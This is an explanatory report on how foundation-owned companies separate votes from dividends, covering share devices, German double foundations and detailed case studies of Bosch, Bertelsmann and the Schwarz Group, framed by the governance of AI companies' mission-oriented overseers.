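# Separating voting control from economic ownership in foundation-owned companies

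## What a share carries and how votes can be separated from dividends

A foundation-owned company is one in which a foundation, or a charity in another legal form, holds a controlling stake, most of the capital, or both. Carlsberg, Rolex, Bosch and IKEA are well-known examples. Many such foundations both cast the votes and collect the dividends. A few founders gave the votes to one body and the dividends to another, and their arrangements bear on the more general question of whether a founder can make the body that controls a company indifferent to what the company is worth.

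The question now matters for artificial intelligence companies. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of the company behind ChatGPT and also owns a large stake in it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of that company's directors through a single share that pays nothing. Both are meant to hold an AI company to its mission, and an overseer that loses money when the company's value falls may hesitate to slow the company down.

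### The rights in a share

The OECD's *Principles of Corporate Governance*, which many countries use as a benchmark, lists the main rights that come with an ordinary share: to sell it, take part in the profits, obtain information and vote at the shareholders' meeting. "Voting rights" means the power to elect the directors and decide a few large matters, such as a change to the company's constitution or a sale of the whole company. Shareholders do not run the business themselves. "Economic rights" means the claim on money: dividends, the proceeds of a sale, and whatever remains after a winding-up.

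Dividends are the visible part of a share's economic rights, and often the smaller part. A company can go twenty years without paying one and still make its shareholders rich, because buyers pay today for profits they expect later. If a control body (the organisation with the decisive votes, whatever its legal form) gave up its dividends but kept the right to sell its shares at the market price, it would still have good reason to watch that price. This is valuation dependence, in which an overseer's wealth, budget or standing falls when the company's market value falls.

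Company law ties votes to capital by default but lets companies separate the two. Delaware law governs many of the largest American companies. The Delaware Code's *§ 212 Voting rights of stockholders; proxies; limitations* (2019) gives each share one vote unless the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, provides otherwise. The code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* allows classes of stock with full, limited or no voting rights. Most other countries are nearly as permissive. In a brief on share structures, the OECD reports that at least 90 percent of the roughly fifty jurisdictions it tracks allow shares without votes, and 60 percent allow shares with unequal votes, up from 44 percent in 2020.

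Opinion on separating votes from dividends has changed more than once. From 1940 to 1986, the New York Stock Exchange barred companies with two classes of shares. The European Commission's 2007 *Report on the Proportionality Principle in the European Union* found that 44 percent of the 464 listed European companies it examined had at least one device that separated control from capital.

### Five devices

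The simplest device is the non-voting share, which earns a dividend but carries no vote. The company sells these to investors, while a few holders keep the voting shares. Sometimes a higher or guaranteed dividend compensates the buyer for the missing vote. Solomon (2020), in *Importance of Inferior Voting Rights*, points out that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, went further than Google or Facebook had by selling the public shares with no votes at all. Some countries cap non-voting shares (France, Korea and Romania at a quarter of the capital), but an example from the OECD brief suggests that the cap does little to stop votes from being separated from dividends. A company with 100 voting shares and 33 non-voting ones is within the limit. If each non-voting share earns 27 times the dividend on a voting share, the voting shareholders have all the votes and about a tenth of the dividends.

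A special share gives its holder powers that don't depend on the amount of capital behind it. The European Commission's consultants call it a priority share. They describe one company where the holder may only propose candidates for the board, and another where the holder can appoint directors or veto decisions of the shareholders' meeting. Governments that privatised state companies often kept such a share, known as a golden share. Campaigners for "steward-ownership", meaning control by people who cannot take the profits for themselves, have adapted it. *Steward-Ownership* (Sanders, 2025) sketches a model in which the people running the company have 99 percent of the votes and no dividends, a foundation has the other 1 percent as a veto share, and any outside investors hold shares without votes.

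The company's constitution can also set votes out of proportion to capital without creating a non-voting class. If 100 shares carry ten votes each and 900 shares carry one, the holders of the 100 have 53 percent of the votes on 10 percent of the capital. Profits can be divided in a third ratio, which German company law permits. Braun and Richter (2007), in *Die Familienstiftung*, give an example of the German double foundation, in which a family foundation and a charity own a company together. The family foundation has 10 percent of the capital and 90 percent of the votes, the charity has the rest, and they split the profit equally. The number of votes can also depend on who owns the share. At Bumble, the dating-app company, a share carries ten votes while the founder or the company's financial backer Blackstone owns it, and one vote when anyone else does. A shareholder challenged this arrangement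 in Delaware's Court of Chancery, in a case heard by Judge Laster.

A voting trust separates votes from dividends using ordinary shares. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 218. Voting trusts and other voting agreements* (2021), shareholders can agree in writing to transfer their stock to a trustee, who votes it for as long as the agreement provides. The former holders usually still receive the dividends. American companies seldom use voting trusts, according to a casebook on the open platform H2O, because a contract about how to vote achieves the same result more easily.

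Depositary receipts, used mainly in the Netherlands, resemble tradable interests in a voting trust. A foundation takes legal title to the shares, keeps the votes, and issues receipts that give buyers the financial rights.

### One company under each device

A hypothetical company has 100 units of capital, 100 votes and €1,000 to pay out this year. A council is meant to control it, while outside investors supply most or all of the money. A rival offers to buy the company, and the investors want to accept but the council does not.

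| Device | Capital (council / investors) | Dividend (council / investors) | Votes (council / investors) | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | 10 / 90 | €100 / €900 | 10 / 90 | Investors |
| Non-voting shares for the investors | 10 / 90 | €100 / €900 | 10 / 0 | Council |
| Special share that appoints three of five directors | 0 / 100 | €0 / €1,000 | 0 / 100 | Investors at the meeting, council on the board |
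| Constitution that gives the council 90 votes and no dividend | 10 / 90 | €0 / €1,000 | 90 / 10 | Council |
| Voting trust with the council as trustee | 0 / 100 | €0 / €1,000 | 100 / 0 | Council, until the agreement ends |
| Depositary receipts issued by the council | 0 / 100 | €0 / €1,000 | 100 / 0 | Council |

Non-voting shares give the council full control and leave it with a tenth of the company. It can refuse the rival's offer, but it would give up its own share of the money, so it is far from indifferent to the offer. Technology founders with two classes of stock are usually in this position.

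Denying the council dividends does not by itself remove its financial interest in a sale, because it still owns ten units of capital. If the council accepts an offer of €20,000 from the rival, it collects €2,000, unless the constitution also excludes it from the proceeds of a sale. A founder who wants the council to have no financial interest in either dividends or a sale has to address both in the constitution.

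With the special share, the council has no money at stake. The share's weakness is that it carries no votes at the shareholders' meeting, where the investors hold all 100, so the council can influence the company only through the three directors it picks. Those directors are still a strong defence, because a rival that bought all 100 ordinary shares would face a board with a majority chosen by the council.

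The voting trust and the receipts produce identical rows for this year but may produce different ones later. A voting trust binds only the shareholders who sign it and lapses when its term ends, while receipts need no renewal. In both cases the council earns nothing from its votes, so it needs another source of money for its staff and lawyers. If the company pays those bills, the council may still have reason to care how well the company does.

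### Why founders give companies to foundations

A foundation can use any of these devices or none. The economist Steen Thomsen has produced much of the research on foundation ownership, partly with funding from Danish foundations that own companies. *What Do We Know (and Not Know) about Industrial Foundations?* (Thomsen 2012) starts with the founder's permanent gift of shares to an entity that has no owners or members and whose board must follow a charter. This form of ownership is rare. *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?* (Thomsen 2026), a Danish survey of the research, gives what Thomsen calls a very rough estimate of perhaps 4,300 companies under 2,500 foundations worldwide. In Denmark, however, such companies account for more than half the value of the stock market.

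Legal writers most often cite succession as the reason owners give a company to a foundation. A foundation does not die, so the shares do not have to pass to heirs who might quarrel over them. *Shareholder foundations of enterprises* (Koele and Feldthusen, 2020) cites research in which only 30 percent of family businesses survive the first handover between generations and 13 percent survive two. Braun and Richter reported in 2007 that some 71,000 family firms a year in Germany needed a successor and only about half found one in the family.

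Founders also want to keep the company out of other people's hands. To show why that takes a foundation, Thomsen considers a founder who cares only about the company's survival. She might burn her share certificates, but her votes and claim on profits would then pass to the remaining shareholders, or the profits would go to managers and employees as higher pay. She needs a recipient, such as a foundation, that will hold the shares and cannot distribute the profits to its own members. The foundation's charter can also require it to keep a majority of the company, which prevents a hostile takeover. Many foundations then let outsiders invest through the first device above or a similar one: they keep the shares with full votes and sell the public shares with limited votes. Carlsberg, Maersk and Novo Nordisk do this, according to the Center for Corporate Governance's *What is Enterprise Foundations?*,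 a guide from Copenhagen Business School.

Charity is a motive in its own right, but it is hard to separate from the wish to save tax. Thomsen notes in his 2026 survey that these foundations are more common in countries such as Denmark and Sweden, where taxes on private wealth used to be very high, and that far fewer Danish owners choose the form now that those taxes have fallen. Tax cannot be the only reason, since many of the large Danish foundations are older than the taxes, but it helps explain the German double foundation. Under the law that Braun and Richter describe, a gift of shares to a charity was exempt from inheritance and gift tax, while a gift to a family foundation was not. A founder who wanted to save tax and keep the family in charge would therefore give most of the capital to the charity and place most of the votes elsewhere. So at least some splits between votes and dividends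 may owe more to tax law than to any theory of good oversight.

### What a foundation's board owes, and to whom

The directors of an ordinary company answer to people with money in it. Shareholders elect them, can vote them out, and can sue if the directors favour one group of owners over another. A foundation may elect the directors of the company it controls, but those directors owe their duties to the company and all its shareholders, including any minority that bought shares on the stock exchange.

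The foundation's own board owes its duty to the purpose in the charter, which may be medical research, the survival of the company, the welfare of its employees or some mixture. A public supervisor oversees the board in place of shareholders. The supervisor can demand accounts and, in extreme cases, replace board members who overpay themselves or give the money to friends, but it checks only legality. As the Center for Corporate Governance explains, no regulator can overturn a foundation's decision merely because it was bad business. The board members do not own the company or receive its profits, and they cannot normally gain by selling it to the highest bidder.

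A charitable foundation's board has a duty to care about the company's value, so special shares or receipts may still be needed to make the foundation indifferent to it. A charity depends on its endowment, and Braun and Richter write that in Germany its board must manage that endowment securely and economically and preserve its real value. Members who breach this duty are personally liable. When the endowment consists of shares in one company, a fall in the share price is a loss to the charity's cause. A conscientious trustee has to care about that loss, perhaps more than a selfish one would, since the money belongs to the sick or the poor. Thomsen observes that holding so much of one company makes little sense by the ordinary standards of charity, and that a range of safer investments would serve the beneficiaries better.

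A rule against private profit therefore leaves valuation dependence in place wherever the charity that votes the shares also relies on them for income. To end that dependence, the founder or the founder's successors must remove all economic rights from the control body. At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charity has more than nine-tenths of the claim on profits but no votes, and forum1.5's *Verantwortungseigentum als alternative Eigentumsform für Unternehmen*, a set of slides from the steward-ownership movement, labels the two halves of this arrangement power and money.

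## The case for full separation: Bosch

Bosch, the Stuttgart engineering group, makes car parts, power tools, household appliances and heating systems, and had sales of €91 billion in 2025. A charity, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, owns about 94 percent of the company but has no votes. A partnership of ten people, the Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand ("industrial trust"), has 93 percent of the votes but owns almost none of the company. German lawyers treat Bosch as the basic model of the double foundation, although neither body is legally a foundation. The charity is a limited company with charitable purposes, and the trust is a limited partnership.

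In *Die Unternehmensverfassung des Hauses Bosch als Grundmodell der Doppelstiftung*, Kögel and Berg (2011) explain and defend the arrangement. Dieter Berg was then managing director of the charity, and Rainer Kögel is a lawyer, so their article presents the case for separation as its practitioners see it. They also report the critics' views, more briefly.

### How the arrangement arose

Robert Bosch founded the company in 1886. In 1921 he set up a holding company, Vermögensverwaltung Bosch GmbH, and made seven trusted men its shareholders. He wanted the company to be well run after his death and to pay for charitable work, and he seems to have cared about the two aims equally. In 1935 he wrote detailed guidelines for the seven. When he died in 1942 they became his executors, with thirty years to devise a constitution for the company that would secure both aims.

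Bosch chose not to create a foundation. According to Kögel and Berg, he did not want to entrust the company's safety to the state or place his life's work under the authority that supervises foundations. The charity is a limited company, so it has no such supervisor, even though it has called itself a "Stiftung" (foundation) since 1969.

The executors needed twenty years. Between 1962 and 1964 the holding company, which already owned 22.5 percent of Bosch, bought most of the remaining shares from the heirs. The heirs accepted a moderate price and put most of the money into foundations of their own. The executors rewrote the holding company's articles to satisfy the rules for charities. The holding company now owned about 86 percent of Bosch, and it gave up the votes on the shares it had bought. A new company, the forerunner of today's trust, took over running the business.

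Tax law shaped much of this design. A German charity pays no tax on income from managing its assets, including ordinary dividends, but pays tax on income from running a business. In the early 1960s the tax authorities considered a charity with more than 25 percent of a company's votes to be running a business. If the charity had kept full votes on its 86 percent, it would have owed tax on its dividends from Bosch.

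Tax cannot be the whole explanation. A 25 percent threshold does not explain why the charity has no votes at all, or who should receive them instead. The rule also became less strict. According to Kögel and Berg, by 2011 a charity's stake in a limited company normally counted as asset management unless the charity had a substantial influence on day-to-day business. Bosch's charity could probably have taken back some votes on those terms, but Bosch kept the separation.

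### Who has the capital and who has the votes

The proportions have hardly changed since 2011, except for the family's. The older figures below come from Kögel and Berg, and most of the newer ones from a breakdown that Bosch published in 2026.

| Holder | Capital, 2011 | Votes, 2011 | Capital, 2026 | Votes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Bosch Stiftung (the charity) | about 92% | none | 94% | none |
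| Industrietreuhand (the trust) | 0.01% | 93.17% | too little to list | 93% |
| Bosch family | 7.36% | 6.83% | 0.001% | 7% |
| ERBO II (a charity the family founded) | – | – | 5% | none |
| Bosch itself | under 1% | none | 1% | none |

The company's articles do this by combining two of the devices described earlier. They remove the votes from the charity's shares and give the trust's tiny holding votes far out of proportion to its size.

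In December 2020, the family gave up a stake of about 7.4 percent, according to the Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020). About 5.4 percentage points went to ERBO II and about 2 points to a fund that the Stiftung administers, which explains the charity's rise from 92 to 94 percent. The family kept 0.001 percent of the capital and about 7 percent of the votes. Like the trust, it now has votes but practically no claim on the company's profits, although the trust can outvote it on everything.

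The trust has two general partners, who are personally liable for its debts, and eight limited partners, who each paid in €6,000. When a partner leaves, the remaining partners choose the successor by majority vote, and the charity has no formal role. Several of the partners also sit on Bosch's supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers.

The partners' direct financial interest is close to zero. If the trust's 0.01 percent stake earned a proportional share of the dividend for 2025, the trust would receive about €29,000, or less than €3,000 per partner. This doesn't show who pays for the partners' time and the trust's other costs, but no partner will grow rich from a rise in Bosch's value. Bosch is a limited company, so it also has no quoted share price for them to watch.

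In 2011 nine people from the family, business and public life held the charity's own shares as trustees. At the end of their term they had to hand their shares to a successor for a fixed price of €1,000. Control of the charity, like control of the company, is therefore not an investment.

The Robert Bosch Stiftung (2026) describes the founder's legacy as a dual mandate to secure the company's continued existence and carry on his social commitment. The trust is responsible for the first half, keeping Bosch in business and financially independent, and the charity is responsible for spending the dividends well.

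### The defenders' case

Under German law, a charity must in principle spend its income within two years, but a manufacturer has to keep much of its profit for years at a time to replace machinery, expand and survive bad markets. Kögel and Berg argue that if one body ran both the charity and the company, each decision about reserves or dividends could bring these two duties into conflict. At Bosch, the vote-holders decide how much the company keeps, and the charity deals only with the money it receives.

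Hans L. Merkle, who ran Bosch at the time, described a different benefit in 1972. The Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* still quotes him as saying that the charity can serve the public "without thereby questioning the company's own business practices". The charity funds work on climate change, for example, while Bosch sells parts for combustion engines. Because the charity has no votes, it need not defend those products or campaign against them. A critic might point out that the arrangement also excuses the company's largest owner from questioning how the company does business.

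Kögel and Berg also regard the split as a defence against takeover, arguing that hardly anyone would want a stake without influence and nobody would pay for influence without the prospect of a return. But investors do buy shares without votes, as they did at Snap, and a buyer of votes can profit without dividends. A carmaker that acquired 93 percent of the votes in Bosch, the world's largest car-parts supplier, could arrange cheap parts for itself. The articles are the stronger barrier, because they restrict transfers of shares, and a shareholders' meeting must approve any sale that would end the charity's majority.

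Even so, having little to gain from a sale reduces the trust's valuation dependence. The council in the earlier example gave up its dividends but still stood to collect a tenth of any purchase price. Bosch's trust has almost no capital to sell, so a high offer for the company would give the trust's partners almost nothing unless the bidder found another way to reward them.

Kögel and Berg acknowledge that separation is dangerous if nobody takes over the influence the charity gives up, because the managers then run the company without effective control. They doubt that a supervisory board alone can replace a strong founder, especially when employees' representatives sit on it. At Bosch those representatives fill half the seats, as German law requires at companies of this size. Kögel and Berg therefore recommend giving control to a separate body to which the rules on employee representation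 do not apply. The trust thus keeps the charity out of the business, but it also excludes employees' representatives from the final say, which many employees would not see as an advantage.

Campaigners for steward-ownership want control of a company to pass from one capable holder to the next, like an office, instead of going to the highest bidder or the owner's heirs, as it normally does. They also want the holders to have no claim on the profits, because people who cannot gain from a decision are more likely to judge it by what the company needs. Bosch's trust closely fits this description because its partners choose their successors and put in only a trivial amount of money.

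Kögel and Berg base much of their defence of the split on German rules about charities, tax and employee representation, and those reasons weaken or vanish in a country with other rules. The campaigners make a claim about human motives, which, if true, should hold anywhere. Bosch is only weak evidence for the campaigners' claim. The company has flourished for decades under the split, but nobody can observe the same company with a charity that votes, and a good product or a series of good managers would explain its success equally well.

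### The German legal dispute

Some German legal scholars have long objected to the double foundation. Kögel and Berg cite Rawert and Reuter as the leading critics, along with a longer list of authors who share their own view. The critics argue, in part, that founders misuse the legal form of the foundation when they use it to control a business. Kögel and Berg answer that the legislature settled the matter in 2002, when its reform of foundation law made clear that foundations may be tied to companies. The objection doesn't apply to Bosch, which achieved the same result without using a foundation.

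The tax objection is more serious. German tax authorities can disregard an arrangement that abuses the law to save tax, and some critics say the double foundation does this. Kögel and Berg reply that company law expressly allows shares without votes, and that the main purpose of Bosch's executors was to separate business from philanthropy, not to save tax. Earlier in the same article, however, they say the tax authorities' 25 percent rule was the decisive reason the charity gave up its votes.

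The two statements can both be true, since the executors may have wanted a separation for Robert Bosch's reasons and then drawn the line where the tax office required it. But the defence against the charge of abuse depends on which motive came first, and people who helped to run the structure are not the best witnesses to that.

Rawert has also argued that a charity's large stake can amount to running a business even when the shares carry no votes, which would make the dividends taxable. Kögel and Berg answer that a shareholder without votes cannot dominate a company, citing a 1971 judgment of the Federal Fiscal Court. They conclude that the criticism mostly concerns what the law ought to be. Judging by the commentators they list, this fairly describes German legal opinion in 2011.

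Other critics say the double foundation is too rigid to run a company and locks up capital the economy could use elsewhere. Kögel and Berg partly agree, and recommend that founders allow later changes to the charter, subject to high hurdles such as the consent of every governing body. But they argue that independence from the capital markets has been a competitive advantage and cite Bosch's growth as proof, an argument that was easier to make in 2011 than it is now.

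### What the charity receives

The critics' most practical complaint is that the charity in a double foundation usually draws "extremely modest income" from its stake, as Reuter put it. Kögel and Berg reject the criticism but do not dispute the amounts, and put the usual payout at 5 to 10 percent of the company's profit. They reply that the law sets no minimum payout, and that the duty to spend income promptly applies to money the charity has received, not to profits kept in the company. Since the charity cannot influence the payout, the tax office cannot blame it for the company's decision to keep the rest.

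This protects the charity's tax status but doesn't resolve Reuter's complaint. The charity's lack of power makes low payouts both possible and lawful. Kögel and Berg propose a remedy for founders designing a new double foundation, who can write a minimum payout of 5 to 10 percent, or a prior claim on profits, into the company's articles. That would set the charity's minimum income at about the level the critics consider too low.

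A small dividend matters less to an ordinary shareholder, because profits kept in the company raise the value of the shares. Bosch's charity cannot easily turn that rise into money, because selling its majority stake requires approval and a buyer would get no votes. In practice, its economic rights amount to whatever dividend the vote-holders allow. For 2025, Bosch paid €289 million in dividends, about 0.6 percent of its €48.4 billion in equity.

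The dividend has at least been reliable. The charity received €61.6 million in 2007, €64.3 million in 2008 and €66.9 million in 2009. In 2009 Bosch made an operating loss of €1.2 billion and drew on its reserves to keep paying the dividend. Recent figures follow the same pattern. They come from company data Bosch published for 2025, its annual report for 2024 (*Ambitions*) and the Robert Bosch Stiftung's accounts for 2025 (*Jahresabschluss und Lagebericht*).

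| Business year | Bosch's profit after tax | Total dividend | Dividend as share of profit | Charity's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €2,640m | €170m | 6% | €151.8m |
| 2024 | €1,332m | €186m | 14% | €166.1m |
| 2025 | loss of about €400m | €289m | paid despite a loss | €258.0m |

The payout ratio for 2023 lies within the range that Kögel and Berg call usual. In 2024 profit halved but the dividend rose, which pushed the ratio above that range. The next dividend was 55 percent higher, after a year in which the group lost money. The charity gets about 89 percent of each payment, slightly less than its share of the capital, perhaps because the articles gave the family's shares a preferential dividend.

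The charity's accounts give no reason for the latest increase. They do show that the charity plans to spend €166.4 million in 2026 on building work at the Robert Bosch Hospital in Stuttgart, more than twice the €64.8 million it has set aside for its other projects and grants. They also show that it agreed its dividend forecast in close consultation with Bosch's managers. The hospital work may therefore explain the increase.

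Few charities depend so heavily on one company. The stake in Bosch makes up more than 90% of the charity's assets at book value. Dividends from Bosch supplied about 90% of its income in 2024 and 75% in 2025, when the charity also sold securities at a profit. It rents its offices from Bosch and keeps its cash, €38 million at the end of 2025, in a clearing account with the company instead of a bank. Its management says the charity relies on the dividend to maintain its grants.

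The split has therefore concentrated financial dependence in the charity rather than removed it. Because the charity has no votes, that dependence should have less influence on decisions about the company. But the charity, which has a hospital to rebuild, can still make its needs known. Its management stays in close touch with Bosch's managers and shareholders about future dividends, and Christof Bosch, the family's spokesman, sits on the charity's board of trustees and was also a partner in the trust in 2024.

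### The downturn and the job cuts

Since 2024 the trust has faced a slump. Electric cars and automated driving, on which Bosch had spent heavily, developed more slowly than the industry expected, and demand in Europe was weak. The trust's partners deliberate in private, so the best evidence of their conduct comes from the supervisory board. Its chairman, Stefan Asenkerschbaumer, is one of the trust's two general partners.

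In the report that he signed for 2024, the board described cost cuts and structural changes that would reduce profit at first but raise it substantially from 2026. The board also approved the largest acquisition in Bosch's history that year, an $8 billion purchase of a heating and air-conditioning business from Johnson Controls and Hitachi. Shareholders who wanted cash might well have opposed it, since profit halved that year. The decision fits the defenders' claim that the structure lets Bosch keep investing when profit falls, although it is too early to know whether the money was well spent.

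Bosch made the cuts in 2025. Stefan Hartung, its chief executive, and Forschner, its finance chief, put the cost of restructuring at €2.7 billion in their speeches at the annual press conference (Hartung and Forschner 2026, *Nach vorne entwickeln*). The operating margin fell from 3.5 to 2 percent of sales. The workforce shrank by about 5,100, to 412,800, but that figure includes people who joined through acquisitions. Without such effects, Bosch shed about 15,000 jobs, most heavily in its car-parts division and in Germany. Managers reached agreements with employees' representatives at every affected German site in that division. Hartung called 2025 a "difficult and sometimes painful year" when Bosch published its preliminary results.

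Bosch raised spending on research and development slightly, to €7.9 billion, but cut investment in plant and equipment from €5.1 billion to €4.1 billion. The dividend of €289 million is small beside either sum, but it is about as much as the whole group's free cash flow that year, €0.3 billion. Employees who lost their jobs may wonder why the dividend had to rise by half at that moment. The defenders can offer a partial answer, which is that the money goes to hospitals, schools and peace work instead of private shareholders.

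Bosch's CEO, Stefan Hartung, resigned unexpectedly in June 2026, according to ntv's *Bosch-Chef Hartung tritt überraschend zurück* (2026). The Munich Eye's *Bosch CEO Stefan Hartung Steps Down Amid Economic Challenges* reported that his deputy, Christian Fischer, would succeed him and that Hartung left at his own request. His resignation is therefore poor evidence that the trust disciplines managers.

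Further cuts followed under the new chief executive. Bosch plans to cut about 900 of 1,800 jobs in Nuremberg by 2029, according to *Nächster Industrie-Schock* (2026), an article on an investors' news site. *Bosch streicht in Abstatt 750 Stellen* (2026), on the same site, reported plans to cut another 750 at Bosch's development centre in Abstatt. In October, the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Bosch ordnet Konzern neu* (2026) reported that about 62,500 employees would move into new subsidiaries and that their working conditions were meant to stay the same.

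During the downturn, the partners took hard commercial decisions even though they had almost no money at stake. They did not shelter jobs at the expense of profit, so these events give little support to the idea that controllers without dividends will be gentler than ordinary shareholders. The trust's mandate is the survival of the company, which a 2 percent margin can threaten, and Bosch still aims for 7 percent. The mandate does not require the partners to put jobs ahead of profit or to hold back a profitable product for the good of outsiders. The downturn did not test whether they would turn down profitable business for some other purpose.

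Bosch's finance chief, Markus Forschner, announced that the company would publish consolidated half-year accounts for the first time in 2026 so that it could issue bonds at more points in the year. Bondholders have no votes and no claim on dividends, but a company that wants to borrow from them on good terms has to care what they think of its profits, even if the people who control it receive none of those profits.

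## Partial separation in Germany: Bertelsmann, the Schwarz Group and Zeiss

Bosch's voting trust owns almost none of the company's capital, and the founder's family cannot outvote it. The media group Bertelsmann and the Schwarz Group, which owns the Lidl and Kaufland supermarkets, have only part of this arrangement. In both groups, foundations or charities hold most of the capital without votes, but the owners who designed these structures gave the votes to people much closer to themselves. The optics company Zeiss is often listed with them, although its foundation has both the votes and the dividends.

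### Bertelsmann

Reinhard Mohn, of the fifth generation of the founding family, took over Bertelsmann, then a medium-sized printing and publishing firm, in 1947. He turned it into an international group that now owns the broadcaster RTL and the book publisher Penguin Random House. Publishers Weekly's *New Structure at Bertelsmann* (1999) quotes him as saying that he owned a single share, "but it's the only voting share".

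Mohn gave up his capital and his votes at different times and to different bodies. He founded a charity, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, in 1977 and transferred most of his capital to it in 1993. Unlike Bosch's charity, it is legally a foundation, under the law of North Rhine-Westphalia (Bertelsmann Stiftung 2025). By 1999 the Stiftung held 68.8 percent of the capital and the family held 20.5 percent. The Zeit foundation held the other 10.7 percent and the same share of the votes. Mohn transferred his votes to a management company, Bertelsmann Verwaltungsgesellschaft (BVG), in July 1999, according to Bertelsmann's *Continuity and Autonomy/Independence for the Company*. These were 89.3 percent of all votes, equal to the combined capital shares of the family and the Stiftung.

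BVG now controls all the votes at Bertelsmann. Bertelsmann's *Shareholder Structure* reports that four foundations indirectly hold 80.9 percent of the capital and the Mohn family indirectly holds the other 19.1 percent. One of the four is called a "Familienstiftung", or family foundation, so charities may own somewhat less than 80.9 percent.

Bertelsmann's chain of control has one more link than Bosch's. Bertelsmann is a partnership limited by shares, a German form in which shareholders put up money and a general partner runs the business. According to Bertelsmann's account of its corporate governance, the general partner is a second company, Bertelsmann Management SE, whose supervisory board appoints the executives who manage the whole group. The partnership's own supervisory board oversees and advises those executives but does not choose them. Someone who controlled only the votes in the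 partnership therefore could not replace the chief executive. BVG controls every vote at the shareholders' meetings of both companies, and those meetings elect the supervisory boards, decide how much profit to distribute and can amend the articles.

BVG's mandate also differs from that of Bosch's trust, which must keep the company in business and financially independent. BVG must protect the continuity of Bertelsmann's management and the corporate culture that Mohn developed, but also represent the interests of the foundations and the family as shareholders. Shareholders have an interest in the value of their shares, so BVG's mandate creates valuation dependence regardless of what its members own personally.

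Six people run BVG through a steering committee, and some of them have money at stake. Three are from the Mohn family and three are from outside it. *The Mohn family*, an entry in an online database of media owners, lists the three relatives as Liz Mohn, Reinhard's widow, and their children Christoph and Brigitte. According to a Bertelsmann announcement, Christoph Mohn succeeded his mother as chairman of the committee in June 2021, when he already chaired Bertelsmann's supervisory board.

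The chairman's veto, which the database entry also mentions, lets Christoph Mohn stop a decision but not force one through, so the entry goes too far in concluding that he ultimately controls the group. With half the seats, the family could already block anything that needs a majority. How much the other three members can do depends on who elects them, which Bertelsmann doesn't say. If the family does, they would be a weak counterweight to it.

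Members of the family also hold positions on both sides of the division between votes and capital. Brigitte Mohn sits on the executive board of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, according to *Bertelsmann*, another entry in the same database. Christof Bosch had a similar double role at Bosch, but as one partner among ten. Reinhard Mohn's grandson Carsten Coesfeld sits on the group's executive board, and Bertelsmann's *Facts & Figures* also lists Thomas Coesfeld as a member. The founder's relatives are thus among those who run the company, supervise it, cast the votes and spend the charity's money.

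### Tax, control and the charity's income

Critics say that this structure saved the Mohns a great deal of tax without reducing their control. Under the exemption for gifts to charities, which Braun and Richter describe, Mohn's children avoided tax on more than two-thirds of the company. That tax bill might have forced them to sell shares. The family gave up most of the dividends but kept control of the company because the votes did not go with the capital.

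Bertelsmann replies that Mohn created the Stiftung to continue his family's social, cultural and political commitment and to guarantee the company's continuity, and that he moved the votes to BVG to keep the company independent of outside influence. This only partly answers the critics, because both explanations can be true of the same decision. Tax was among Mohn's considerations when he founded the Stiftung, and avoiding a tax bill that might break up the company is one way to guarantee its continuity.

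Whether the public got a fair return for the lost tax depends on what the charity receives, and Bertelsmann's structure may have an advantage over Bosch's here. The partners in Bosch's trust have no personal reason to pay a dividend. Bertelsmann's charity has no vote either, but the Mohn family holds half the seats in the control body and has a reason to pay dividends because it owns 19.1 percent of the company. If every share earns the same dividend, the family cannot pay itself €1 million without the foundations receiving more than €4 million.

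The same stake is a drawback if the controllers are meant to be indifferent to money, since selling Bertelsmann at a high price could make the family very rich. The Mohns have shown no sign of wanting to sell despite this incentive, because of BVG's mandate and their own attachment to the company.

### The Schwarz Group

The Schwarz Group, which is about twice the size of Bosch, reported revenue of €185.6 billion and 604,000 employees in its latest annual figures. Dieter Schwarz took over the business, which then had 30 stores, when his father died in 1977. In 1999 he withdrew from management and transferred his ownership to a charity, the Dieter Schwarz Stiftung. Like Bosch's, this "Stiftung" is legally a limited company with charitable purposes. It mainly funds education and research, according to *Dieter Schwarz Foundation*, an encyclopedia entry.

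The clearest account of the Schwarz Group's ownership is *Risk Governance von unternehmensverbundenen Stiftungen* (Dutzi, 2016), a set of conference slides from the University of Siegen. It shows a holding company with two owners. The charity has 99.9 percent of the capital and no votes, while Schwarz Unternehmenstreuhand KG, a limited partnership whose name means roughly "business trust", has the other 0.1 percent and all the votes. These figures are ten years old, and the group does not repeat them in its announcements about its leaders and results.

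On paper, the Schwarz Group separates votes from ownership even more completely than Bosch, where the family still has 7 percent of the votes. The trust company's 0.1 percent stake is small, but it is ten times the share that Bosch's trust has, and the Schwarz Group is bigger. If the group were worth, say, €50 billion, the stake would be worth €50 million. The articles of association determine whether the partners could ever turn it into money, and Bosch's articles restrict any transfer.

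The founder's family gets money another way. Dutzi shows two family foundations in the structure and says their statutes define the distributions the family receives. If the statutes fix the amounts, the family is more like a lender than a shareholder, because it needs the company to stay healthy enough to pay but gains little if profits double.

### Who sits in Schwarz's trust company

The Schwarz Group discloses less than Bosch, which names the people who join and leave its trust. Deutscher Bundestag's *Schwarz Unternehmenstreuhand KG* (2023), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, names the three people who could legally represent the trust company that year: Gerd Chrzanowski, the general partner, and Hermann-Josef Hoffmann and Jürgen Schreiber, the managing directors. The entry does not list the other partners, so it does not show whether anyone from outside the group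 had a say.

The trust company registered an interest in 51 fields of policy, including fisheries, food safety, road transport and cybersecurity. The list looks like that of a retailer's head office, since a passive holder of voting rights would have no need to follow fisheries policy. The trust company's leaders also come from the retailer.

In December 2005 the trade publisher dfv (2005) reported that a Lidl board member named Pötter was leaving to become deputy chairman of the supervisory board and an "extraordinary member" of the trust company. The general partner at the time, Klaus Gehrig, had run Lidl for years. Chrzanowski followed the same path. He joined the group in 2000, became deputy general partner in 2019 and took charge of Lidl in 2020. A seat in the trust company seems to have been the last stage of a career in the group, and people appointed this way are unlikely to overrule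 its managers.

Dieter Schwarz left the group's management in 1999 but held its most powerful office, that of general partner, 22 years later, having either kept or regained it. In October 2021 the Schwarz Group (2021) announced that he would hand over "his mandate as general partner" to Chrzanowski on 1 December. The group presented the handover as planned and described the preparation at length, but did not explain in the announcement who could remove Chrzanowski or choose his successor. Chrzanowski still held the office in July 2026, when the group quoted him as general partner.

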